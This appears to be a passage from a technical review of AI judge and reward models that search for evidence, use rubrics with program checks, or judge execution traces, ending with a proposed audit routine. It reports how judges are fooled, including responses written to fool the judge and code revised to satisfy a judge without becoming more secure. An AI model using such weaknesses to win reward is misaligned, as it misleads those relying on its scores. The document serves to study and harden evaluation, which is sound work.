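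These results suggest why an instruction can fail when a judge already reads its evidence correctly. If the judge's problem is response anchoring, telling it to look at the TikTok chart only asks for something it already does. The judge needs a different way of getting from its reading to its verdict. An instruction can influence that step, but it can't guarantee that the verdict will agree with the reading.

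### Judges that fetch their own evidence

When ARM-Thinker, the reward model from Ding and colleagues, compares two answers about a long document, a judgment can go like this:

1. The judge receives the question, both answers and an overview image of the pages, and writes down what it needs to check.
2. It sends a query to a search tool, which returns up to five matching pages joined into one image.
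3. It reads those pages. If they don't settle the question, it can search again or open a page by number.
4. It compares the answers with what it found and names the better one.

For a question about a single detailed picture, the judge can instead specify a rectangle, and a tool crops and enlarges that part.

ARM-Thinker is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was first trained to imitate about 46,000 examples, around 6,000 of which came from tasks that involve tools. Two stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first rewarded the correct format and any attempt to use a tool. The second rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus if at least one tool call had succeeded. Ding and colleagues intend this bonus for calls that contribute to the verdict, but the formula doesn't test whether they did.

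The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on ARMBench-VL, a benchmark that they designed to require tools.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 44.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2 | 64.6 |

Tools made the untrained model slightly worse. Training raised the score by 13.1 points without tools, and adding tools after training raised it by another 5.4. About a third of the benchmark tests whether a response obeys constraints such as a word limit, so some tools count words instead of inspecting an image or document. On the document questions, where retrieval should matter most, ARM-Thinker scored only 52.4% with tools, compared with about 50% for guessing.

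In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only judge called OpenRM to search Wikipedia and scientific papers. In one example, OpenRM compared two answers about how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A was a narrative with examples, including a soup of supposedly Ottoman origin, and Answer B was a numbered list of five influences. OpenRM first wrote that A was more detailed, then searched Wikipedia for foreign influences on Romanian culture. The results concerned Slavic influences, which it considered consistent with A. It chose A for the reason it had given before the search, without ever checking the claim about the soup.

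OpenRM is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 27,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For each pair, a strong model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as the better one. OpenRM received a reward for a correct verdict, and an additional reward for choosing a suitable tool if the verdict was correct. Without the tool reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed from its internal knowledge. When it received the tool reward even for wrong verdicts, it searched too much.

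OpenRM scored 91.3% on new pairs of the same kind. The closest comparison without tools is RM-R1, a judge based on the same Qwen model and trained on the same data, which scored 68.0%. Their training methods also differ, so searching may account for only part of the 23-point lead. Giving general models tools through a prompt raised scores less, from 54.1% to 62.8% for GPT-4o and from 58.3% to 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1.

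The way Hu and colleagues made the pairs could also have created a shortcut, because answers written with a document may differ from the others in style as well as accuracy. On the medical pairs, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 33% and 44% without tools, below the 50% expected from guessing. All three tended to prefer the answers labelled as worse, so some feature of the text evidently separated the two kinds of answer, and training could teach a judge to use that feature to pick the answers labelled as better. Running OpenRM with a search tool that returns nothing would show how much of its accuracy depends on searching.

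### Did the judge use what it found?

A tool call shows that the judge requested evidence, but the result may not have affected the verdict. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) define a judge as agentic only if it carries out checks and uses their results. They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over judges with fixed inputs. Those benchmarks mostly measure preferences, and many of their items may not require outside evidence.

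An accuracy gain from tools, such as ARM-Thinker's 5.4 points, doesn't show which verdicts depended on the tools. The judge also reasons again after each tool call, which could improve accuracy by itself.

A swap test on the tool's output would be more direct. The tester pauses the judge after it calls the tool, replaces the result with one that supports the other answer, and lets the judge continue. The verdict should reverse. In a second run, the tester returns the original pages in a different order, and the verdict should stay the same. For the cropping tool, returning the full image instead of the enlarged region would show whether the enlargement helped or only the additional reasoning did.

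The test would also reveal judges that decide before they search, as OpenRM may have done. A developer could reduce this risk by preventing the judge from commenting on the answers' quality until it receives the first search result.

### Letting a program make the comparison

If a judge reads correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, a developer can have the model do the reading and a program draw the conclusion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They split each rubric into separate criteria, about three per question, and handle each criterion in one of two ways.

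If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data work this way. For the others, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference, a language model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

For the TikTok question, the model would extract "5.2 million" from the wrong answer, and the program would compare it with 5,200 million and reject it. The model's opinion of the answer would not affect that comparison. To keep it that way, the rules forbid criteria that ask the model for a yes-or-no judgment and then have a program check the "yes".

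Yu and colleagues also withhold the correct value from the model when it extracts a value from the response, because it might copy the correct one instead of reading the response. They never show it the image either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. To test these precautions, they built 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the judge wrongly gave credit. All figures are percentages.

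| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No information hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Showing the judge more evidence made it slightly worse, because the judge could use the image to fill gaps in the response. The differences were modest, and the full system still gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of the hardest cases. Accuracy on ordinary responses was nearly the same for all four versions, so a standard test would not have shown the effect.

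A judge that never sees the image depends entirely on the rubric for its facts. Other models wrote the rubrics from the available references, and if a rubric records the wrong number of likes, the program will score every answer against that number. The judge model also needed training to follow the procedure. It handled 71.7% of criteria correctly before training and 95.0% afterwards.

Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the complete method raised the trained model's average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. This comparison tests all of Yu and colleagues' changes together, including the more detailed rubrics, so it doesn't show how much hiding the image contributed.

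### Deciding from an execution trace

Running a program can produce evidence that is easier to judge than the code itself. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in FALCON, a system that looks for security flaws. One model writes short scripts that attack the code, without specifying the expected result. FALCON runs each script in isolation and records a trace that includes the inputs, outputs, errors and side effects.

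Before judging a trace, FALCON checks that the attack script tested the code. A script might instead replace the function it is supposed to attack, or carry out the dangerous operation itself. In tests with agents that edit whole software projects, these checks rejected 11.4% of the scripts.

The verifier then applies fixed rules in order. It marks the code insecure if the program crashed from a memory error, or if one of 21 detectors found signs of a successful attack, such as an injected command that ran. If the trace contains nothing suspicious, a simple rule marks the code secure. Only the remaining uncertain traces go to a language model. An "insecure" verdict from the rules is therefore always based on something that happened when the program ran, but "secure" means only that this attack exposed no flaw.

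The table compares this verifier with GPT-5.2 working alone on the same tests. Costs cover model use and are shown relative to the cost of GPT-5.2 reading the source code.

| Method | Accuracy | Secure cases wrongly flagged | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5.2 if uncertain | 98.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 reads every trace | 88.0% | 23.9% | 52 |
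| GPT-5.2 reads the source code | 61.2% | 50.4% | 100 |

Replacing the source code with a trace raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points. With a trace, the model has to judge only one event, whereas with source code it has to consider everything that might happen. Even with the trace, the model raised about ten times as many false alarms as the rules. These figures come from attacks that the benchmark supplied, so they don't show how often FALCON finds a flaw without help.

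Le and colleagues also tested whether fixing code to satisfy a judge makes it more secure. GPT-5.4 mini revised its programs over five rounds, using feedback from either FALCON or a model that read the source code. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked and were secure. With FALCON, the share that passed rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. With the other judge, the share that the judge considered secure rose by 16 points, but the share that passed the hidden tests didn't improve.

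The difference was similar in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with FALCON's fixed rules passed 68.7% of the hidden tests, compared with 57.1% and 54.5% for two rewards that never ran the code. The reward used in this training left out the language model and penalised only flaws that the rules detected, so that false alarms wouldn't teach the model being trained to avoid correct code.

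### An audit for your own judge

A team can check its own judge by combining the tests described so far. The routine below is a synthesis, and no single study has tried it as a whole. It uses 200 typical items and scores each one seven times:

| Call | Evidence | Answer | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | Gives the starting verdict |
| 2 | Original | Original | Shows how much verdicts vary by chance |
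| 3 | Blank | Original | The judge declines or becomes less certain |
| 4 | Changed so that the correct verdict reverses | Original | The verdict reverses |
| 5 | Changed in an irrelevant way | Original | The verdict stays the same |
| 6 | Original | Edited so that the correct verdict reverses | The verdict reverses |
| 7 | Blank | Edited | The judge can't tell this answer from the one in call 3 |

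Half of the items should start with a wrong answer that becomes right in calls 4 and 6. Otherwise, a judge that lowers its score after any change would pass. The changes in call 4 should be small and believable, because many judges that notice an unrelated image miss a single altered number. Passing call 6 counts only if the judge also passes call 7, because a judge can recognize an edit by its wording.

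The team then sets a minimum for calls 4 and 6 and a maximum for call 5. For call 5, a reasonable limit is that irrelevant changes alter at most 5% of verdicts beyond the variation in call 2. The minimum should depend on the type of evidence. For written reference answers, 95% is realistic, since GPT-5 reached that level even with absurd replacements. For small edits to images, the best judge in Khanbayov and Kurban's test had a net response of only 0.70, so a 95% minimum might rule out every judge. With 200 items, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points.

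The audit takes 1,400 judgments, 1,200 more than scoring the items once. That would add 1.2% to the cost of a project with 100,000 judgments. Comparing pairs of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Judges that use tools also cost more per judgment. ARM-Thinker made about 1.1 tool calls per judgment late in training, so 1,400 judgments would require nearly 3,000 model calls. Human time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to confirm that the 400 changes in calls 4 and 6 reverse the correct verdict. The team can reuse the items whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the format of the evidence.

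When a judge fails call 4, the team can ask it what the changed evidence shows, without showing it the answer. If the judge describes the evidence correctly, a program could compare that description with the answer. If not, the judge needs a clearer view of the evidence, such as an enlarged crop, or the team needs a better model.
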